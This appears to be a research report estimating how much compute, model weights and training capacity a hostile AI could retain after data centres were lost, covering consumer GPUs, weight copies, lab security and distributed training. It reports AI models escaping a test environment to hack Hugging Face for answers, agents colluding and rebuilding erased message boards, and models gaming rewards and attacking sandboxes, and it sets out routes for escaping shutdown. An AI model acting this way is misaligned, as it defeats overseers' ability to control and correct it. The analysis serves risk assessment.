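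About 5 billion smartphones are in use, but a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 15 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, more than an ordinary phone can spare. The low case therefore excludes phones. The high case assumes that a tenth of them can run a much smaller model at 1% of an H100's speed, and that a tenth of those are available at once, since heavy computation soon heats a phone and drains its battery.

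| Hardware | Low case, in H100-equivalents | High case, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | 150 million × 5% × 0.1 × 10% = 75,000 | 220 million × 36% × 0.2 × 50% = 7.9 million |
| High-memory desktops | 1 million × 0.02 × 10% = 2,000 | 20 million × 0.05 × 50% = 500,000 |
| Phones | 0 | 5 billion × 10% × 0.01 × 10% = 500,000 |
| Total | about 77,000 | about 8.9 million |

The low case equals 0.2% of the 35 million H100-equivalents in data centres, and the high case equals 25%. The low case counts only cards with 24 GB of memory, enough for a model with 27 billion parameters. The high case also accepts 16 GB cards, which hold about 12 billion, so much of its extra compute could run only weaker models. It also rates them all as if they were as fast as an RTX 5090.

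Counting more kinds of device would raise the number of machines more than the total compute. Peddie, in *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter*, forecasts almost 3 billion graphics processors in PCs by 2029, but expects only a quarter of PCs to have a separate one. That could mean about 500 million separate graphics chips in laptops, in addition to the cards in desktops. If a tenth of the laptop chips had 16 GB of memory and ran at a tenth of an H100's speed, and half of those were available at once, they would add 2.5 million H100-equivalents to the high case. The table also leaves out edge devices such as cars and factory controllers. Most of these have less memory than a good gaming card, and their processors are busy whenever the devices are in use.

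The most thorough study of consumer cards as a substitute for AI chips is *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It estimates how many cards Chinese buyers could accumulate despite American restrictions on selling them data-centre chips. It simulates three scenarios to 2035: legal imports that avoid provoking tighter controls, massive investment, and stricter enforcement. The buyers could probably acquire millions of cards this decade, it concludes, and better policy and enforcement could cut the number to about a third of that.

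A million RTX 5090s would amount to about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of what data centres hold today. A determined buyer with a state's money might get this much from each million cards, after years of purchases and with its own buildings to put them in. In the low case, all the world's suitable gaming cards that are free at a given moment provide less than half as much, mostly because a buyer that owns its cards can run them all day.

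Consumer hardware is also falling behind data-centre hardware. Peddie expects the number of gaming cards to shrink slowly, while data-centre compute grew 2.6-fold in the past year. IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would be about three times as fast as consumer cards at training large models in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. It notes that chip makers have a commercial reason to widen this gap, since companies that can't use cheap gaming cards must buy expensive data-centre chips. High-end consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much as those chips and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar.

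### Why raw speed overstates what the devices are worth

Converting a gaming card into a fifth of an H100 takes account only of how fast it does arithmetic. When a card generates text for a single user, it spends most of its time waiting for memory. It has to read every active parameter once for each token, so the fastest it can go is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

where bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from its memory each second. The RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 GB a second. With a 20 GB model it can therefore produce at most 90 tokens a second. Each token takes about 80 billion operations, so the card performs some 7 trillion operations a second, only 3% of the speed on its label.

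An H100 that serves one user wastes arithmetic capacity in the same way. Data centres avoid this by processing many conversations together, so the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. But each conversation needs its own working memory. Under Epoch's assumptions, an RTX 5090 holding a 40-billion-parameter model has room for only one conversation of 8,000 tokens, while an 80 GB H100 holding the same model has room for seven. Data-centre chips also have fast links to one another, so they can split a large model between them and still serve many users at once.

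Memory bandwidth limits high-memory desktops and laptops even more. Hugging Face's article gives 546 GB a second for Apple's M4 Max, less than a third of the RTX 5090's figure. For a model with 70 billion parameters, all active, the chip must read about 40 GB per token and generates 8 to 12 tokens a second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts model with 5.1 billion active parameters, runs at 40 to 60 tokens a second. Speed on these machines drops by 30 to 50% once the text passes about 10,000 tokens.

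*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that chips built for data centres gave substantially more correct answers than local chips for the same electrical power, even when serving one user at a time. Their lead was larger when measured by total energy, because they also finished sooner. But local machines are improving quickly. The paper found that their accuracy per unit of energy rose 18-fold in 16 months, with better chips contributing about a factor of six and better models a factor of three.

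### Splitting a model across machines

A model that doesn't fit on one device can be split across several. The usual method over slow connections is to give each machine a consecutive block of the model's layers. The first machine runs its block and sends the result to the second, and so on. The last machine produces the token, and the first can't begin the next token until it has that one.

Distance then adds a delay to every token. Suppose 16 machines in different homes hold a one-trillion-parameter model, and each message between them takes 30 milliseconds to arrive. Passing through all 16 machines takes about half a second per token, not counting computation, so the group produces about two tokens a second. An answer of 20,000 tokens takes more than two and a half hours. If the 44 cards that Kimi-K3 needs were each in a different home, the same answer would take more than seven hours.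 In one room, the cards would exchange messages in well under a millisecond, so the delay would hardly matter.

While each machine waits for the others, it can work on other conversations, so the group's total output may be respectable even though each answer is slow. The messages between machines are also small, at about 32 kilobytes per token for a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second could therefore pass on about 75 tokens a second across all conversations. A hostile AI could do slow research this way, but it would struggle with anything that requires quick reactions.

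A long chain is also fragile. If each home computer is available 95% of the time and failures are independent, all the computers in a chain of 16 are available together only 44% of the time, and in a chain of 44, only 10%. Spare machines that hold copies of the same layers would help, but they would use memory that could have held another copy of the model.

A hostile AI too large for one card would therefore have to run slowly while split across machines, gather hardware in one place where people could more easily notice it, or hand work to smaller models. Smaller models run well on scattered machines, but they are less capable and may not share the larger AI's goals.

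### How far behind the frontier a single card is

How much a hostile AI loses by relying on smaller models depends on how good they are. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card costing under $2,500 with the best models of any size. It plotted scores against release dates, fitted a straight line to each group and measured the average distance between the lines. The models that fit on a single card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

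The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, which has hard science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. On LM Arena, where people compare two answers and vote for the better one, the lag was longest, at 12.4 months. The first three figures partly overlap because the index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. LM Arena is the most independent of the four measures.

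Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?* supports this. It compared open and closed models of all sizes and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. If tuning hides a similar amount of the lag for models that run on gaming cards, the true lag is probably closer to a year than to six months.

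The lag is short mainly because models of a given quality keep getting smaller. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard and found that the size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Puri accepts that many of these models may be overfitted to the tests. The leaderboard also closed in February 2025, so we can infer little from its data about the newest models. Another study, of 51 open models, found that the number of parameters needed for a given performance halves every three and a half months, which is almost the same rate (about elevenfold a year). But that study used public benchmarks too, so the agreement doesn't rule out overfitting.

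Epoch AI hasn't updated its measurement for consumer hardware. Its *Open-weight models* has newer figures, but only for open models of any size, which trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first part of 2026. The newest measurement for hardware that a person might own is Hugging Face's, from May 2026. It tracks the best open model that runs at five tokens a second or more on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026.

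The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 40 on a benchmark index doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 20. The scores also come from full-precision models, and the compressed versions that fit on a laptop typically lose a few points. Qwen3.6 27B, which takes only 15 GB, scored 46, so a 24 GB gaming card could run a better model in May 2026 than a 128 GB laptop could seven months earlier.

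The software founder Ahmad Osman, whose company sells tools for running models locally, expects the trend to continue. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to engineers, Osman (2026) predicted that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM 5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters. To fit on the card, an equally good model would have to be about 19 times smaller. At a tenfold reduction per year, that would take 15 months, so the forecast is reasonable if the trend lasts. Osman also claimed that iPhones can already match GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of 2024, but this claim has less support because Osman named neither a model nor a test.

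These measurements don't cover the long, independent work that would matter most to a hostile AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, studied the agents that leading companies were using internally in early 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes how these agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. If the lag of 6 to 12 months also applied to this kind of work, a gaming card could run such an agent by early 2027. It may well take longer, because long projects need more working memory than gaming cards have.

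### How much a hostile AI could command

The totals in the table count idle machines regardless of who controls them. A hostile AI could use only those whose owners lent or rented them to it, knowingly or not, or lost control of them. Volunteer computing networks show that some owners lend their machines, but nobody knows how many would lend them to an AI whose purpose they didn't understand.

In 2024 METR published a threat model of "rogue replication", in which AI agents outside human control earn money, spend it on compute and run more copies of themselves. Its researchers found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication but disagreed about whether weak agents would get past 10,000 H100-equivalents. By 2026 METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small deployment without permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or protect it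 from a determined shutdown. It expected sturdier deployments to become much more plausible within months.

That judgement concerns a company looking for agents on its own computers, where it can read the logs and cut the power. Scattered machines have millions of owners, and no owner can see them all, so the older disagreement is still relevant to such machines. However, the threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents is now about 0.03% of the world's AI compute, down from perhaps 0.2% when METR wrote.

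To reach 10,000 H100-equivalents on consumer hardware, a hostile AI would need 13% of the available compute in the low case, but only about 0.1% in the high case. If each card provides a tenth of an H100's compute, the AI would need 100,000 cards running full time. Osman describes eight RTX 3090s, Nvidia's 24 GB gaming card from 2020, running roughly 15 agents with a 27-billion-parameter model, or about two per card. At that rate, 100,000 cards would run about 200,000 agents. A model as large as Kimi-K3 would need at least 59 of these cards per copy, so 100,000 cards would run fewer than 1,700 copies, and each copy would be slow unless its cards were close together.

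There is a good case that people could shut such agents out of most of the chip supply. A few companies design nearly all advanced chips, and governments could make them and their distributors check who is buying. Controls on new chips would soon cover most of the stock because it is growing so fast. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips in use today would be only 15% of the total in two years, even if none failed. Agents confined to old cards would fall further behind the companies that could still buy new ones. Their growth would also be hard to hide, since more copies use more electricity, move more money and leave more traces for investigators.

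China's experience with export controls suggests how much such a barrier might let through. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock. So the controls kept out most of the chips, but the median estimate of what got through is 66 times METR's threshold. A hostile AI would have a harder time than the smugglers' customers, who could install the chips in ordinary buildings in a country whose government wasn't looking for them. Its disadvantage would shrink if a government sheltered it.

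Controls on new sales don't affect the cards people already own. There are at least 150 million of them, no register shows where they are, and many will keep working for years. They also become more useful as models shrink. When the RTX 3090 came out, no open model could do useful work as an agent, but the card can now run one that does. Export-style controls could probably keep a hostile AI below a few per cent of the world's compute, and perhaps far below, but they could not deny it the tens of thousands of old gaming cards that a smaller AI would need to keep running.

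## Tracing the copies of a model's weights

Old gaming cards are useless to a hostile AI without a model to run on them. People could therefore try to deny it the weights as well as the hardware, but they would have to find every copy, and for many models nobody knows how many copies exist.

### Why weights are harder to deny than chips

Anyone with a model's weights on a disk can copy them within hours, whereas a chip is in one place and takes months to replace. The disk can also be stored unplugged for years. Even Kimi-K3's weights would take up only 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one large hard disk.

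The file is also worth far more than the disk that holds it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND on protecting weights from theft, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a model, someone who has the weights needs only its architecture, which is harder to keep secret, and enough computing power for inference. The study puts the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent, the $78 million spent on training GPT-4 would buy about 16 trillion tokens.

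Since one missed copy is enough to bring a model back, the chance of removing it falls quickly as the copies multiply. Suppose there are n stored copies, and searchers have the same independent chance q of finding each one. Then

chance of finding every copy = q^n

If searchers have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, their chance of finding every copy is 90% for 10 copies, 37% for 100 and about one in 23,000 for 1,000. In practice, the chances aren't independent. A company's ten backups may all be on one list, so searchers who have the list will find all ten, but they may have almost no chance of finding a disk that its owner has hidden. The searchers also don't know how many copies exist, because somebody who hands over a disk can't prove that there isn't another.

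### Who holds the copies

Models differ greatly in how many people hold them. The table shows what would happen if a strike destroyed all the large data centres.

| Kind of model | Who has stored copies | What the strike would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model of one laboratory | The laboratory | Probably every copy, unless a backup is somewhere else |
| Closed model served from several clouds | The laboratory, on its own and rented machines in many buildings | Nearly all running copies, and every stored copy only if no backup survives |
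| Leaked model | The laboratory and an unknown number of other people | The machines that run it at scale, but not the model |
| Open-weight model | Anyone who downloaded it | The machines that run it at scale and the main download sites, but not the model |

Even an internal model is more than one file. During training, a laboratory saves intermediate versions called checkpoints. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in February 2026 the company went back to a checkpoint of its Mythos Preview model, discarding three days of training, because the model had begun to game its rewards. Laboratories also make variants of a finished model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) lists versions without safeguards, versions trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour, and versions with extra training for cybersecurity. Each of these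 versions is a separate file that could restore most of the model's abilities. Still, the laboratory can keep a list of them because it made them all.

A model that serves the public has far more running copies. If a laboratory used 800,000 H100-equivalents to serve one model and each copy needed 16, the chips' memory would hold 50,000 copies. Those copies disappear when the power fails, but the stored files from which the servers loaded them remain. To remove the model, a government would therefore have to order companies to erase their disks as well as switch off their data centres, and then check that the disks had been erased. Several companies might be involved, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, all offer Anthropic's Claude models through their clouds.

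Once a model's weights leak, its developer can no longer control how many copies exist. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody publicly posted the files, which took up about 130 gigabytes for the largest model. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded them and were passing them on. Within days a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop. Meta released its successor, Llama 2, for general download in July 2023.

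According to Nevo and colleagues, the weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had leaked by 2024. They cite reports on LLaMA and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Neither company could undo its leak, but both models are now obsolete. Much smaller models outperform the original LLaMA, so its surviving copies would add almost nothing to a hostile AI's residual capacity. A leak matters most in the months when few other models are as good.

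The developer of a published model never controlled the copies. According to the RAND study, securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public. A strike that destroyed the servers from which most people download open-weight models would slow the spread of new copies but wouldn't affect those already on people's disks. The number of such models is also rising. In the middle of July 2026, according to the investor Tunguz (2026), Moonshot released Kimi-K3 and the American start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters.

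### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

People can't realistically remove every copy of the best open-weight model, so a hostile AI with the necessary hardware could still run a model at least that capable after a strike. Epoch AI compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In May 2026, it found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

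The lag is the time since a closed model first did as well. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines it for a different index as

lag = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had an equal or higher score. The same rule works on Epoch's scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Three days after its release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, nearly 8 points higher.

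The scores are uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5 Pro (156 to 167). The average over several models is more reliable than any one comparison.

This definition of lag also covers only past progress. yaroslavvb notes that GLM-5.2, an open model with a score of 51, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already had 60. Open models will reach 60 in 3.4 months only if the lag stays constant.

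The gap between open and closed models has varied so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks and found that DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Epoch AI had earlier put the average gap at three months and about 7 points, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. A change from three months to four is too small to establish a trend.

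Cyber capabilities matter more to denial than general test scores do. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in these capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). On Epoch AI's test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. Since the gap on private benchmarks was 8 to 10 months, four months is probably near the low end of the true lag for demanding work.

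All these comparisons leave out models that laboratories haven't released. Let h be the time between a laboratory finishing an internal model and some company releasing a closed model that is equally good. The open-weight lag behind the internal frontier is then

total lag = h + public lag

If h is three months and the public lag is four to ten months, open models are 7 to 13 months behind the strongest model in existence. No one has published a measurement of h, which differs between models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most capable and dangerous models probably run inside the companies, where outsiders can hardly examine them.

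When developers keep their strongest models internal, those models have the fewest copies and holders, so people have the best chance of removing them. Other developers also can't train on the models' answers, a technique called distillation that can help a weaker model catch up. But outsiders don't know what the models can do, so they may not know that a model needs to be denied hardware.

The lag also limits how long removing an internal model would help. If a laboratory's model became dangerous in January and people erased every copy, an open-weight model with similar abilities might appear by the end of the year. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match its own models' hacking abilities. The open models might not be hostile, but people could not withdraw them after their release.

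### Using a model, acting through it and holding a copy

News reports often use "leak" or "escape" to describe very different events. Someone who uses a model through its owner's servers sends it text and gets text back, but doesn't have the weights. A model running on its owner's servers can also act on outside computers, for example by operating a website or breaking into one. In both cases the owner can stop the model by switching off its servers. Only someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the owner. Two incidents in 2026 show why this distinction matters.

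In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave only selected partners access to it. A small group in a private online forum gained access the same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported two weeks later that the group was still using the model, though not for cyberattacks. The article describes people using the model on somebody else's servers, although the headline calls this a leak.

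Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond one outside vendor or affected its own systems (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, reported that three people were involved and that Anthropic had revoked their access. None of these accounts reports that anyone obtained the weights. Revoking access to the servers would not stop someone with a copy of the weights from using the model.

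Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed a security executive who inferred that China must already have breached the system, since a random forum had. This is a guess about access, and the case is better evidence that a company can lose control over who uses a model than that it can lose the model itself.

In July, several models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models, to find answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI.

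Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but that it had found no evidence of changes to its public models (Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI didn't mention any weights leaving its systems, although it didn't expressly rule this out. By OpenAI's account, the agents reached far beyond its network while the models stayed on its computers. Switching off the servers running the models would then have stopped the agents everywhere at once, and programs they had left on other machines would have had no model to direct them.

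After the intrusion, OpenAI deactivated the internal model, encrypted its weights and restricted researchers' access to them (OpenAI (2026)). It could do this because, as far as anyone has reported, it held all the copies. No company could do the same to Kimi-K3, because no single company holds every copy of its weights.

But the incident also shows that such control may come late. OpenAI dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May, and a team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the company's security alarm didn't lead to a broad investigation until 19 July. A model trying to copy its weights would have had more than two months before that investigation began. In controlled tests, researchers have told models to copy themselves to other machines, and some have succeeded in simplified settings, but getting a frontier model out of a guarded laboratory is much harder.

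### How well laboratories protect their weights

The number of copies depends on security, and Nevo and colleagues developed the standard way to rate it. They reviewed real attacks, interviewed 32 experts and identified about 38 distinct ways to steal weights, about a dozen of which were probably feasible only for states. They defined five security levels according to the attackers that each should stop. A laboratory at Level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. At Level 4 it can probably stop most routine operations by the leading state agencies, and at Level 5 it could plausibly stop most of their top-priority ones.

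The study judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and that developing the necessary measures might take five years. Its recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Both would also make it easier to deny a hostile AI its hardware, because people would have fewer copies to find. They conflict with companies' commercial interest in spreading a model across many data centres to serve more customers.

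The study also proposes physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. At one megabyte a second, a five-terabyte file would take about 58 days to copy out, which gives the laboratory time to notice. Bigger models would take longer, one of the few ways in which size makes a model easier to keep in one place.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the Mythos incident, judges that the leading companies are broadly at Level 3, with a few measures closer to Level 4. This is one analyst's judgement, based on public documents because companies don't publish full security audits. There are signs of improvement since then. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems containing weights, and had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150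 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI said it was tightening access to weights too.

In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for Level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It gives laboratories something to build towards, but it doesn't protect any weights until they put it into practice.

RAND's levels describe human attackers, and a hostile AI could start from a better position. Laboratories use their own models to write code and run experiments, so a hostile model might already have permission to use systems that an outside attacker would have to break into. Anthropic now lists its own models hacking their way out of its systems as a risk, alongside theft. A laboratory that could keep out a foreign intelligence service would still have to monitor its own models.

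Protecting the file also doesn't protect everything that went into it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the know-how behind a model, which is spread across source code, documents and people's memories. A person can pass on some of it in a short conversation. If people destroyed every copy of a model's weights, those who knew how to build the model could train a similar one, provided they had enough compute, money and time for another training run.

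### Whether a surviving model is the same opponent

Many models would survive a strike, and most of them would not be the hostile AI. If that AI were a closed model and people destroyed all its copies, the open-weight models left on people's disks would come from other developers and might have quite different goals. Some might help people, as open models did when Hugging Face used them to investigate the July intrusion. So the number of surviving models is a poor measure of how many opponents remain.

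Deterrence depends on whether the surviving models would continue what the hostile AI was trying to do. An AI that wants some change in the world could be content with any successor that would bring it about, while an AI that cares only about its own continued operation gains nothing from the survival of a different model. Whether a copy is "the same" AI in a deeper sense matters for deterrence only if the hostile AI itself cares about it.

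An exact copy of the hostile AI's weights is the clearest case of a survivor that might continue its work, but exact copies can behave differently. In the Hugging Face incident, instances of the same model received different tasks and saw different messages. Most of those that OpenAI describes worked together, but some refused to take part in what they called hacking, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI later found that running the same kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The goals a model pursues therefore depend partly on its circumstances, and these would be different for a copy that somebody loads from a disk after a strike.

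The same incident also provides evidence on the other side. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the system its agents had been using to exchange messages, which happened to erase everything they had written there. Within days, agents running the internal model set up a new message board and resumed the same kind of behaviour. They didn't need their old notes, because they had the same weights and were working on similar tasks. A hostile AI that lost its records in a strike might likewise return to its old aims if its weights survived and people gave it similar work.

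Further training can change a model more deeply. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The original model didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment made a model worse, but it suggests that a fine-tuned copy can have very different aims from the original. Somebody who retrained a surviving copy of a hostile AI might make it harmless, or might wrongly believe they had done so.

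A hostile AI that expected to lose its own weights might try to train an open-weight model to carry on for it. It would have to give that model its goals and be sure the model had adopted them, which human developers still can't do reliably. If the AI couldn't do it either, losing its own weights would be a serious setback even if thousands of other models survived.

But different models don't need identical goals to work together. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI found that agents did not always distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent told it to go ahead. These models came from one company and had similar training, so the case is weaker evidence of how models from different developers would behave. Still, a hostile AI might recruit a surviving model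 without retraining it, and people would have to judge from the model's behaviour whether it was working for the hostile AI.

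## Judging whether scattered machines can train a stronger model

After a strike, a hostile AI could keep running the models that survived. To train a stronger one, it would need many machines to work on the same weights, and the links between machines outside data centres are far too slow for ordinary training methods.

### Why training needs constant communication

Data parallelism is the simplest way to split a training run across machines. Each machine holds a full copy of the model and uses its own part of a batch of text to compute a gradient, a list of numbers that shows which way to shift each weight. The machines average their gradients and all make the same shift, which keeps the copies identical, then start the next batch.

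A gradient has one number for every weight, so the machines exchange a file as large as the model at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for home computers that upload 60 megabits a second. The example is a model like DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. In batches of 63 million tokens, it needs about 235,000 updates. Each number takes 32 bits and the averaging sends the equivalent of two gradients over each link, so one update takes

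2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

and all 235,000 take about 5,000 years. To finish each exchange within ten minutes, the model could have only about 600 million parameters.

Inside a data centre the same exchange is quick, because the links carry hundreds of gigabits a second with delays of a few microseconds (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). *Agora* also notes that one failed machine holds up all the others. Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, although Meta could swap out any chip that failed. Home computers join and drop out far more often. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, considered it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers.

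Owners of large data centres can buy faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible training run across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre, and estimates that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Nvidia has tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. A strike that destroyed only the biggest clusters could therefore leave several medium-sized ones able to train together, if the fibre between them survived. Homes and small server rooms don't have such fibre, so they have to send less data.

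### Sending updates less often

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, introduced in 2023, lets each machine train alone for a while. Every machine takes H steps on its own data, and only then do the machines compare how far their weights have moved. They average the movements:

Δ = [(w₀ − w₁) + (w₀ − w₂) + … + (w₀ − w_M)] ÷ M

where M is the number of machines, w₀ the weights they all started from, and w₁ to w_M the weights that each machine has reached. They treat Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient, use it to update the shared weights, and start again from the same point.

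With H at 500, the machines communicate a five-hundredth as often, which would cut the 5,000 years to about ten. In the original tests, exchanging every 500 steps reduced performance only slightly. Long gaps may hurt larger models more, though. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found that going from 100 to 1,000 steps between exchanges made little difference to a model with 160 million parameters, but noticeably harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion.

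Adding machines also costs performance, because each copy drifts in its own direction between exchanges. Using measurements from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one machine to eight is as bad as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase does the same damage, then

extra compute needed = 1.5^(log₈ n)

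where n is the number of machines. That gives a factor of about 2.5 for 100 machines and 6 for 10,000. The second figure is a rough guess, since it stretches a measurement at eight machines more than a thousandfold.

The tests with more machines have used only tiny models. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested up to 128 copies of a model with 178 million parameters, while earlier work had stopped at about 20 copies. At 128 copies, DiLoCo's loss, the measure of the model's prediction errors, was 16.5% higher than with ordinary training. A newer method reduced that to 9.7%. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so closing a gap that wide would take a lot of extra computation. The same paper reports that adding machines hurts DiLoCo less as the model gets larger, which suggests that the penalty would be smaller for a model worth training. But a scattered network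 would have slow links as well as many machines, and slow links require long gaps between synchronizations, which larger models seem to tolerate badly.

A May 2026 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, also treats distributed training as more expensive and less efficient than training in one place.

### Shorter messages and less waiting

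The machines can also shrink each message. Sending 4 bits per number instead of 32 cuts the traffic by a factor of eight, and would bring the ten years down to about 15 months. They can go further by sending only the largest changes. Covenant-72B, a model that the company Covenant AI trained over the internet, is an extreme case. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how each participant divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Every number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, which averages out at

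64 × (2 + 12) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per weight

or less than a 146th of the usual 32. This throws away most of the update. To limit the damage, each participant keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to its next update, so that a small change in a consistent direction eventually gets through.

Even with short messages, chips stand idle while the machines exchange them. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet by the company Prime Intellect, the machines computed for about 38 minutes and then spent about eight minutes synchronising. A later version of DiLoCo sends one part of the model at a time while the chips keep training, but the updates arrive after the weights they apply to have changed. How much this delay harms training depends on the method. *LACCO* (2026) tested a model with 134 million parameters on 16 machines and found that one way of overlapping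 communication with computation raised DiLoCo's loss from 3.14 to 3.45, while the paper's own method raised it only to 3.15.

Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, also stops the machines from waiting for one another. It divides the chips into groups, and a central synchroniser combines updates from whichever groups have sent them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated hardware failures on the scale of 1.2 million chips. With eight groups, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can shrink to exclude failed chips. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that training continued in tests after whole groups had dropped out. If a hostile AI were training a model this way, destroying one site might slow the run without ending it, although the synchroniser would remain a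 weak point.

The method still needs good connections. In a simulation of eight data centres, it used 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Even 0.84 gigabits a second is 14 times Epoch AI's figure for a typical home's upload speed.

### Splitting a model across home computers

DiLoCo assumes that each participant can hold the whole model, and training takes much more memory than inference. Besides the weights, a machine must store gradients and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. With common methods, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with half a byte for running a compressed model. A 32 GB gaming card that can run a model with 40 billion parameters can therefore train one with only about 2 billion.

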